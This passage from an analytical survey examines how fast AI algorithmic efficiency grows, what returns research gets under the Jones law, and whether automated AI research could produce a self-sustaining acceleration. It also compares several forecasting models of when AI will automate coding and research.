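Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year compounds to only 27-fold over seven years. If that rate applied to the whole period since GPT-2, other sources, such as data, model size and hardware, would have to account for the remaining factor of 26 in the 700-fold change. Retraining GPT-2 on current chips with its original recipe and data would show how much of that factor came from hardware.

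## Returns to research: the index as both product and input

The studies so far estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, has grown. Forecasters also want to know how much research that growth required, because AI systems now do some of the research. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms, so A becomes an input to its own production. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

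### The Jones law

The usual starting point is a formula that Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain an economy's productivity. Applied to algorithms, it is

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here g_A is the growth rate of A, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponents λ and β are unrelated to the quantities that had those letters in earlier sections. Doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

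Suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate g_R and that g_A is also steady. Taking logarithms of both sides and following them over time gives

0 = λ × g_R − β × g_A, and therefore λ/β = g_A/g_R.

The returns to research, r, is the growth rate of the innovation index, A, divided by the growth rate of research effort. Growth rates here are natural logarithms of yearly factors, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If A triples each year while research effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6.

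The value 1 is a dividing line in one important case. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

g_A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

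### A ratio without its parts

Data from a period of steady growth can determine r, but not λ or β individually. If A and R have both doubled every year, λ = β = 1 fits the record exactly, and so does λ = β = 0.2. The two versions make different predictions only when research effort departs from its usual growth trend.

Suppose research effort suddenly jumps to twice its old path and then continues to double each year. With exponents of 1, the growth rate of A doubles at once, and after a year A is 50% higher than it would have been. With exponents of 0.2, the growth rate rises by only 15%, and after a year A is 10% higher. A eventually approaches twice its old path in both cases, but it takes under four years to come within 5% of that level with exponents of 1 and nearly twenty with exponents of 0.2. A laboratory that automated its research quickly would cause this kind of jump, so predicting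 the first few years afterward requires λ as well as r.

Real records can be almost perfectly steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that American productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ², so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about three.

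### Estimates from six fields

Erdil and colleagues compare several ways of estimating r. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by that of inputs. With enough data, an analyst can add random shocks to the Jones law and find the exponents that make the observed data most probable. They used this method for American productivity and computer chess. With very little data, an analyst can start with a wide range of plausible exponents and use Bayes' rule to narrow it, as they did for the other four fields in the table.

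| Field | r from dividing growth rates | r from the fitted law | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American total factor productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Learning video games from fewer attempts | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| Solving logical formulas | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
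| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |

The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew at 55% a year while its developers' testing grew at 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. At the fitted value, 23% growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so the fitted law implies that Stockfish was far from steady growth and its progress was slowing. Dividing growth rates overstates r when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up. It could therefore understate r for AI laboratories if they have recently started to expand faster, because efficiency growth would not yet have caught up.

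The American estimate has a more basic weakness, which is that a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). In chess, the evidence that testing mattered was much stronger (p = 0.004). But developers may do more testing when they expect large gains, which is the selection problem that Marschak and Andrews described for firms. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument to correct this but did not find a convincing one.

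Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had used the same American data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Assuming λ is 1, they estimated an r of about 0.32. They also studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress had required more and more research. Most of the software estimates of r are higher, and several have central values above 1. But if the measured number of researchers did not drive productivity, the American estimate is a poor benchmark.

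### The choice of measure

The output in these calculations is often itself a latent variable. For chess, Erdil and colleagues converted strength into efficiency by treating a gain of 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of speed. If a doubling took only half as many points, the same record would imply that efficiency grew twice as fast, and dividing the growth rates would give 4.8. The high estimate for logical formulas rests on a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this statement with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency to get a two-year doubling for algorithms. National accounts have a similar problem. One study put Chinese productivity growth from 1978 to 2004 at 3.6% a year, while another series for Chinese output implies productivity growth near zero.

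Research effort is also hard to measure. For the four fields with little data, Erdil and colleagues counted authors of papers on selected topics. For chess, they could have counted people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller, so counting it gives a lower r. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of American researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates. They left out the falling price of light because they could not construct a research series that covered everything from electric generators to LEDs.

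For AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that r was 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as preliminary evidence that diminishing returns would not stop an acceleration after full automation. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a lower estimate of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). It divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories (0.86).

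Tadepalli's numerator is mainly the efficiency of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, but the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The efficiency growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration.

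### Research effort as a second index

Counting staff leaves out the computing power that researchers use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one index of effort, R. Like A, it is a latent variable. They calculate its growth as

g_R = the sum over inputs of (share of research spending × growth rate).

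The formula uses the cost shares in place of elasticities, as growth accounting does. It assumes that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, but it does not require an assumption about returns to scale. Setting R to double when all inputs double is a normalisation, because the exponent λ accounts for the difference if the pace of discovery less than doubles.

For example, suppose a third of spending goes on staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and two thirds on chips, whose number grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows at a log rate of ⅓ × 0.92 + ⅔ × 1.19 = 1.10, or threefold a year. Using this figure instead of staff growth alone would lower Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to 0.84, below the dividing line, though his model deliberately excludes experimental compute.

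The compute used by AI researchers could change the result further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, an annual growth rate of 9.2. This compute adds 0.09 to g_R if it averaged 1% of research spending over that period, or 0.92 if it averaged 10%, which would nearly double g_R. No laboratory has published this share of spending.

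Another way to measure R is to divide total research spending by an index of input prices. But chip prices per operation fall quickly while wages do not, and no existing price index reflects the mix that AI laboratories buy.

### The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human staff or compute. Their condition is a product of three elasticities:

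(returns to research) × (response of R to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1.

Suppose A rises by 1%. Capability then rises by a percentage equal to the third elasticity, and research effort rises by that percentage times the second elasticity. The extra effort raises A again, by an amount that depends on the returns to research, r. If this second rise in A is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last. If research effort were proportional to A, the second and third elasticities would multiply to 1, and improvements would grow each round if r exceeded 1, as before.

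They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose spacing is partly arbitrary. This does not affect the product. If Epoch AI split every point in two, a given rise in A would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much research effort. Even stretching the scale unevenly changes nothing at a given level of capability, because the unit cancels:

(change in ln R per point) × (points per unit of ln A) = change in ln R per unit of ln A.

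The units of the other two indices also cancel. Replacing A with its square would double r and halve the response of research effort to A.

The cancellation requires both uses of the index to share one scale. Combining responses from different editions of the ECI could give the wrong product even if each response was correct in its own edition. Errors can cancel in the same way. If training for benchmarks adds 10% to every capability gap, it overstates the points gained from better algorithms and understates the research effort gained per point. But the two estimates usually come from different models and periods, in which the distortion may differ.

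### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The numerator is the threefold yearly growth of A from the 2024 study of language-model loss, and the denominator reflects recent growth in staff and chips of roughly the same size. For the response of capability to A, they use a regression of the ECI on the logarithm of training compute, T, with a slope of about 6.5. In other words, tenfold compute adds about 15 points, and they assume that tenfold A adds the same. The condition therefore requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least

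1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if its research were 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual effect, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which gives (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, well below 1.

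They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The figure also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it describes people's work rather than total research effort. If staff account for a third of research effort, making each person four times as productive raises R only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. The loop could therefore already be strong enough, even though the average is below the threshold.

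Cost shares provide a check on the middle elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite work implying that one more ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying this by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers gives the effect on R. For that effect to reach 15%, the share would have to be about half under the 30% estimate, and even the entire budget would be slightly too little under the 15% estimate.

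### Faster efficiency growth lowers the slope

The calibration appears very sensitive to how fast A grows. Ho's best guess for the whole of training is that A grows tenfold a year, which makes the returns to research ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. With the slope still at 6.5, the threshold falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%. The estimated 9% now exceeds the threshold, which reverses the conclusion.

However, the slope cannot stay at 6.5 if the calculation is to match the historical record. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. Under C = F(A × T), the slope has to satisfy

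slope × (ln 10 + ln 4.5) = 15,

so it is only 3.9. The threshold becomes 1/(2.1 × 3.9), or about 12%, and 9% again falls short. This recalculation is not in the paper, and the table extends it to other growth rates, with research effort growing threefold a year throughout.

| Yearly growth of A | Returns to research | Threshold if the slope stays at 6.5 | Slope that fits the record | Threshold with that slope |
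|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 5.8 | 17% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 3.9 | 12% |
| 60× | 3.7 | 4% | 2.7 | 10% |

If A grew faster than analysts thought, research produced more efficiency than they thought, but each gain in efficiency did less for capability. Writing G for the yearly gain in points and g_T for the growth rate of compute, the threshold is

(g_R/G) × (1 + g_T/g_A).

Even if A grew infinitely fast, the threshold could not fall below g_R/G, which is 7.3% here. For a return of 8.7% per point to exceed the threshold, A would have to grow more than 3,000-fold a year. This calculation depends much less on the growth of A than the original one appears to.

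The slope of 6.5 is probably too high, because a regression on compute alone also picks up the effect of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues used the Llama families to hold algorithms fixed, and those families imply a slope of about 4.1 on the ECI scale. Their main estimate is that A grows sixfold a year. Together these figures give a threshold of 15%, the same as the original calibration.

The growth of research effort has a more direct effect, because the capability record does not constrain it. The calibration divides efficiency growth from 2012 to 2023 by input growth measured mostly in later years. If research effort only doubled each year in the earlier period, r would be 1.6, and the threshold would be about 10% with the original slope.

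### Gains that came from larger training runs

The condition holds training compute fixed, so it should include only the efficiency gains that research would produce without larger runs. When innovations are scale-dependent, the measured growth of A also includes gains from using existing methods at a larger scale. Attributing those gains to research overstates its returns.

The LSTM experiments suggest how large this error could be. If the 1.8-fold yearly rise in the Transformer's advantage accounted for part of a threefold yearly rise in A, research would have raised A only 1.7-fold a year (3/1.8). The returns to research would fall from 1 to 0.46, and the threshold would rise from 15% to about 33%. Extra compute would also raise capability both directly and by making existing algorithms more valuable. The slope for algorithms would therefore be lower than the slope for compute, which would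 raise the threshold further.

One of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools removes the scale-dependent part entirely. It leaves a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or growth of 0.09 a year. Dividing this by 0.86 gives returns of about 0.1, compared with 1.07 for the pooled figure. The 0.09 is extrapolated from very small models, and it could be higher if researchers with fixed compute looked for different things.

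### Whether researchers can replace experiments

More capable AI systems can increase the supply of research labour quickly, but testing ideas still requires compute. The effect on R depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and research compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. Research effort grows about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, grows 10-fold if σ is 1, doubles if σ is 0.5, and does not grow if σ is zero. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so extra AI labour can't sustain an acceleration unless each discovery makes the next one easier.

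Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories minimise costs,

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute. They then tried a model in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. As those runs grow, the same compute is enough for fewer experiments. Adding training compute to the regression to account for this changed the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

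The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct records of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second model is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. Once that regression controls for training compute, only the number of staff still varies.

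The first result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages as laboratories expanded, so the response to prices is hard to separate from other changes over time. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this one changes what the result implies about self-sustaining acceleration. Using local wages as an instrument left both main results roughly the same, though it could not correct for the missing data on research compute.

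Experiments with AI agents provide more direct evidence about a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. The study tested one narrow task, and newer agents may not stop at the same point.

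### Data that laboratories could publish

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. To estimate the growth of A, Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for efficiency measurements at several scales. The efficiency measurements would help distinguish gains from research at fixed compute from those added by larger runs.

For research effort, they ask for annual spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, along with a price index for those inputs. They also ask for staff numbers by seniority and role, because headcounts can include people who do no research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to give standardised figures, including how they divide research spending, to governments and outside auditors.

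Even with spending records, we would still not know how a more capable model affects research. The most convincing evidence would come from randomly giving teams models of different capability and measuring what they produce. To estimate σ, laboratories could also randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

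The last question could reveal λ, which cannot be inferred from steady growth. Doubling every input doubles R, so if managers expect the pace of discovery to rise by only half, λ is about 0.58. The other two questions are less informative about σ because a doubling is too small a change to distinguish clearly between its possible values. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort 1.33-fold if σ were 0.5 and 1.47-fold if it were 2.58, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart. A trial that increased AI labour 100-fold while holding compute fixed would distinguish the two values, because research effort would rise about twofold with the lower σ and 35-fold with the higher.

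## Forecasts of research automation: the index removed, assumed or simulated

A condition on elasticities can show whether AI research would speed itself up, but not when. To forecast a date, a modeller has to project algorithmic efficiency, A, even though its past values are unobserved. Three recent models handle this differently. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cancel A out of their equations. The AI Futures Model simulates the research that produces A. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes a value for A's present growth rate and draws most other parameters from ranges he considers plausible.

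The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model build on Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE. Both earlier models used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the training compute that human-level AI would require. They divided AI research into tasks that AI systems take over as effective compute rises, and modeled how the automated work raises A. Davidson's model also covered hardware research and growth in compute spending, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* notes. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with his original settings. Compute and efficiency then grew faster than he had expected, and updating the model to reflect this growth moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

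Newer forecasts often rely on what AI systems can already do, as measured by the time horizon METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

### Cancelling efficiency out

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the time horizon, H, depends on effective compute, H = F(A × T), and that A follows the Jones law with experimental compute, E, as the only input to research. The derivation has three steps:

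1. Let γ be the percentage by which H rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then growth of H = γ × (growth of T + growth of A).
2. When E grows steadily, the Jones law makes A grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
3. If training and experiments each use a constant share of total compute, T and E grow at the same rate as the total. Therefore growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

The index A no longer appears. A forecaster doesn't need separate values for γ, λ and β, because γ × (1 + λ/β) equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

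To estimate this ratio, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used METR's measurements of OpenAI's models. They estimated OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP, which required guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. Compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1.

OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With those projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, whereas the simple trend reaches it in 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would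 slip by one year and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

### What two straight lines leave open

The forecast depends on both compute and the horizon having grown at constant rates. If they did, the equations imply that γ was constant, which makes F a power law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that the same power law holds after 2025.

The historical record cannot confirm that compute was what drove A. Suppose γ is 0.454, their estimate, while compute grows fourfold a year and A grows 3.5-fold, the rate their calculations imply. The horizon then grows by a factor of

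e^(0.454 × (ln 4 + ln 3.5)) = 3.3

a year, which means it doubles every seven months, as METR originally found. Now let compute growth fall to twofold a year, half the old rate in logarithms. If A depends entirely on experimental compute, the doubling time rises to 14 months. If A would have grown 3.5-fold a year anyway, the doubling time rises to only about 9 months. Both versions fit the past equally well, so the research law, which nobody has tested separately, determines how long the delay is.

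Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tested a version of the research law that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This test does not cover AI systems that replace researchers. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only acceleration, because more labour of any kind has no effect when compute is the only constraint.

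Step 2 also takes time. After compute growth changes, the growth rate of A approaches its new level at a rate of roughly λ times the growth rate of E. If E doubles every year, half the adjustment takes about one year when λ is 1 and about five years when λ is 0.2. The paper omits this transition because the adjustment is expected to be fast. With a small λ, A would keep growing quickly well into the slowdown, and the delays would be shorter.

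The power law has some experimental support. Within a model family that shares a training recipe, A is fixed, so a graph of log H against log T should be a straight line. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly inferring horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within their groups of data points, and 95% after they corrected for uneven ratios of text to model size. The line levelled off slightly at the top, and a curve that allowed for this fitted better. Using that curve increased the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They do not consider two families decisive, and they note that the test cannot distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant.

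More recent data cast doubt on the constant growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates horizon growth at about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. If the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth were still 1, compute would also have had to start growing 10-fold a year. The post instead attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that developers scaled up from a very low base, and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who estimated the ratio only from the recent period would get about twice the earlier value and predict twice as much horizon growth after a slowdown.

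### Simulating the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its model to predict when AI will automate coding and then research itself. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model contains a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AI systems can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped logistic curve.
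2. Human and AI labour combine into total coding labour. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one third, so the tasks AI does badly hold back the rest. Adding labour in parallel brings diminishing returns, and four times as much counts as only twice as much.
3. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments. Here σ is about 0.87.
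4. Multiplying throughput by research taste gives research effort. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and it also improves with effective compute.
5. The Jones law converts research effort into growth in A. Multiplying A by T gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Time horizon is an input from outside the loop. Forecasters guess the horizon an Automated Coder would need, extrapolate METR's trend to that horizon, and convert the result into a required level of effective compute.

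Nobody directly observes A, research effort or throughput. The trend in time horizons and the past growth of compute and staff come from data, while many of the other values are what *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls intuitive guesses. The estimate of how fast research taste improves falls between the two, because the forecasters based it on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. The guesses can be very wide, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 for the speed-up in research from unlimited coding labour.

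Research taste can sustain an acceleration without more coding labour or compute. If taste rises as A^m, so does research effort, and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. This happens in 38% of the simulations in the December 2025 version. With median parameters and only taste improving, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, defend this level of detail because a model makes their reasoning explicit and lets readers substitute other guesses. Simple extrapolation also leaves out slower growth in compute, automation of research, and the possibility that doubling the horizon may become harder or easier. Rebuilding their earlier model, from the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast of full coding automation three to five years later, a larger change than new data had caused. About two years of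 that came from modeling a smaller effect of early automation. The old model had implicitly assumed that raising A never gets harder, so permanently doubling research effort would have doubled the growth rate of A forever.

### How the model sets the present growth of A

The growth rate of A in 2024 is an input to the model, not a result of the simulation. The forecasters then calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces present conditions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) connects effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) through a linear relationship between ECI and log effective compute. It sets present effective compute equal to an ECI of 161 and its present growth rate equal to 15 ECI points a year.

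This guarantees agreement with the ECI for any growth rate of A, because a faster rate only makes each tenfold increase in effective compute add fewer points. The match therefore doesn't support the growth rate the forecasters chose.

Calibration can also introduce errors. The original model approximated present progress by what humans would have achieved without AI help, which became less accurate as AI tools improved. For example, suppose the horizon grows tenfold a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude, including 0.2 from AI assistance. A modeller who leaves out that assistance concludes that one order of magnitude of effective compute multiplies the horizon by ten. When the simulation then includes the assistance, it predicts that the horizon grows 16-fold a year (10^1.2) instead of tenfold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrects this error, which would have made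 Automated Coder dates too early.

### One parameter, twenty-one years

Thomas Kwa studied the AI Futures Model before writing a simpler one. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, he reports that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor (d), could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter is the ratio of the effort needed for each doubling of the horizon to the effort needed for the previous doubling. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress.

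The table shows why this matters. It assumes that the horizon is now 16 hours, that the next doubling takes five months, and that effective compute grows steadily. Seven doublings raise the horizon to about one working year, and fourteen raise it to about 130 working years.

| d | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 130-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47 | 140 | never |
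| 1 | 35 | 70 | never |
| 0.9 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 24 | 25 |

The required horizon, which is also a guess, matters greatly when d is 1 or more and much less when d is 0.8. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo preferred a d below 1 because he expects AI systems eventually to outperform humans on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite. Assuming exponential growth instead delayed his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. He said he might also have to change the required horizon, since the choice of d affects what a given horizon means.

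A few years of data give a poor estimate of d. The acceleration after 2023 could mean that d is below 1, but growth in reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern even if d equals 1. Kokotajlo leaned towards the second explanation, partly because other benchmarks accelerated at the same time.

### Uplift and revenue as anchors

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and added two other ways to set the required capability.

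They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version has three parameters: present uplift, the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, and the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo set these to 2, five months and 20. So (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder then arrives around May 2028.

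Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months. Present uplift matters more. Starting at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, adds almost two years, because (uplift − 1) is then only 0.04.

The measurements are biased in opposite directions. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier, is probably too high. The value of 1.04 comes from METR's study of open-source developers, and the participants probably gained less than average. METR (2026) reported that some developers would no longer work without AI even for $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the greatest uplift.

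Coding is also only part of research. In another note, METR (2026) used a formula that multiplies research output by M^b, where M is the factor by which code output increases and b is the share of time researchers spend coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, their research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, assuming that AI does not speed up the rest of their work.

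The other new anchor is revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this relation to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They note that profit margins and the share of compute used to serve customers also affect revenue.

Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date. But all three use the same simulated path of effective compute, and he set each method's parameters by judgment. The update acknowledges possible unconscious bias and discloses that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own values. Agreement between the three methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

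### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and reduced them to eight. He left out time horizon and research taste, and used a single compute series for both research and training. In the notation used here,

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × T^ζ × A^(1 − β)

f/(1 − f) = (A × T/M)^v.

L is the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and M the effective compute at which half the tasks are automated. The exponents α and ζ measure how research responds to labour and compute, and v determines how quickly automation spreads. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of tasks has the same effect as employing 100 times as many people. But if α is 0.2, research becomes only 2.5 times as fast.

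Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, based on other models and conversations. He assumes that in January 2026 A was growing fivefold a year and AI had automated between 25% and 50% of tasks. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute has to rise 4.5- to 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. He sets the exponent β between 0.3 and 1. He also assumes that staff numbers double each year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth gradually slows.

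A rough calculation from these assumptions puts 99% automation in late 2031. Effective compute initially grows 5 × 2.6, or 13-fold, a year. Raising f from 37.5% to 99% means raising f/(1 − f) from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute has to rise 165^2.85-fold, or about 2 million-fold, which takes 5.7 years at the initial pace. Kwa's simulations also include automation, diminishing returns and slower compute growth, and their median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

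In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. High values of β and 1/v delayed automation most. The median automation date stayed before 2036 unless 1/v exceeded 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moved it only to 2034. The division of research between labour and compute had little effect because both inputs grow quickly. To be conservative, he assumed that the capability trend has no built-in acceleration, that automation is never complete, and that tasks cannot substitute for one another.

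Kwa thinks backtesting the model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. When f is close to zero, L/(1 − f) is almost equal to L, so the growth of A before 2025 contains almost no information about v.

### When the prior supplies the answer

Kwa used priors, which are probability distributions expressing what he considered plausible, and did not fit the model to data. Bayes' rule updates a prior by giving more weight to parameter values that make the observations more probable. If every value of a parameter makes the observations equally probable, the weights do not change, and the prior determines the answer however many observations there are. The range of forecast dates then reflects how uncertain the forecaster was about the parameter before seeing any data.

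Individually reasonable priors can conflict when combined. Kwa drew each assumption independently, so a high β can occur together with fivefold annual growth in A. When β is 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = research output, and A is the sum of all past output. If A is set to 1 in January 2026, fivefold annual growth means that research was then adding to A at a rate of ln 5, or about 1.6, a year. If staff and compute had been growing at Kwa's initial rates, with α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, research output would have grown at a log rate of 0.81 a year. All past output would then add up to 1.6/0.81, or about 2.0, which is twice the value set for A. Traced backwards, A would reach zero about ten months before January 2026, although capable models existed then. This calculation is not in Kwa's note and ignores the small effect of early automation. With these inputs, β has to be about 0.5 or lower to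 avoid the contradiction.

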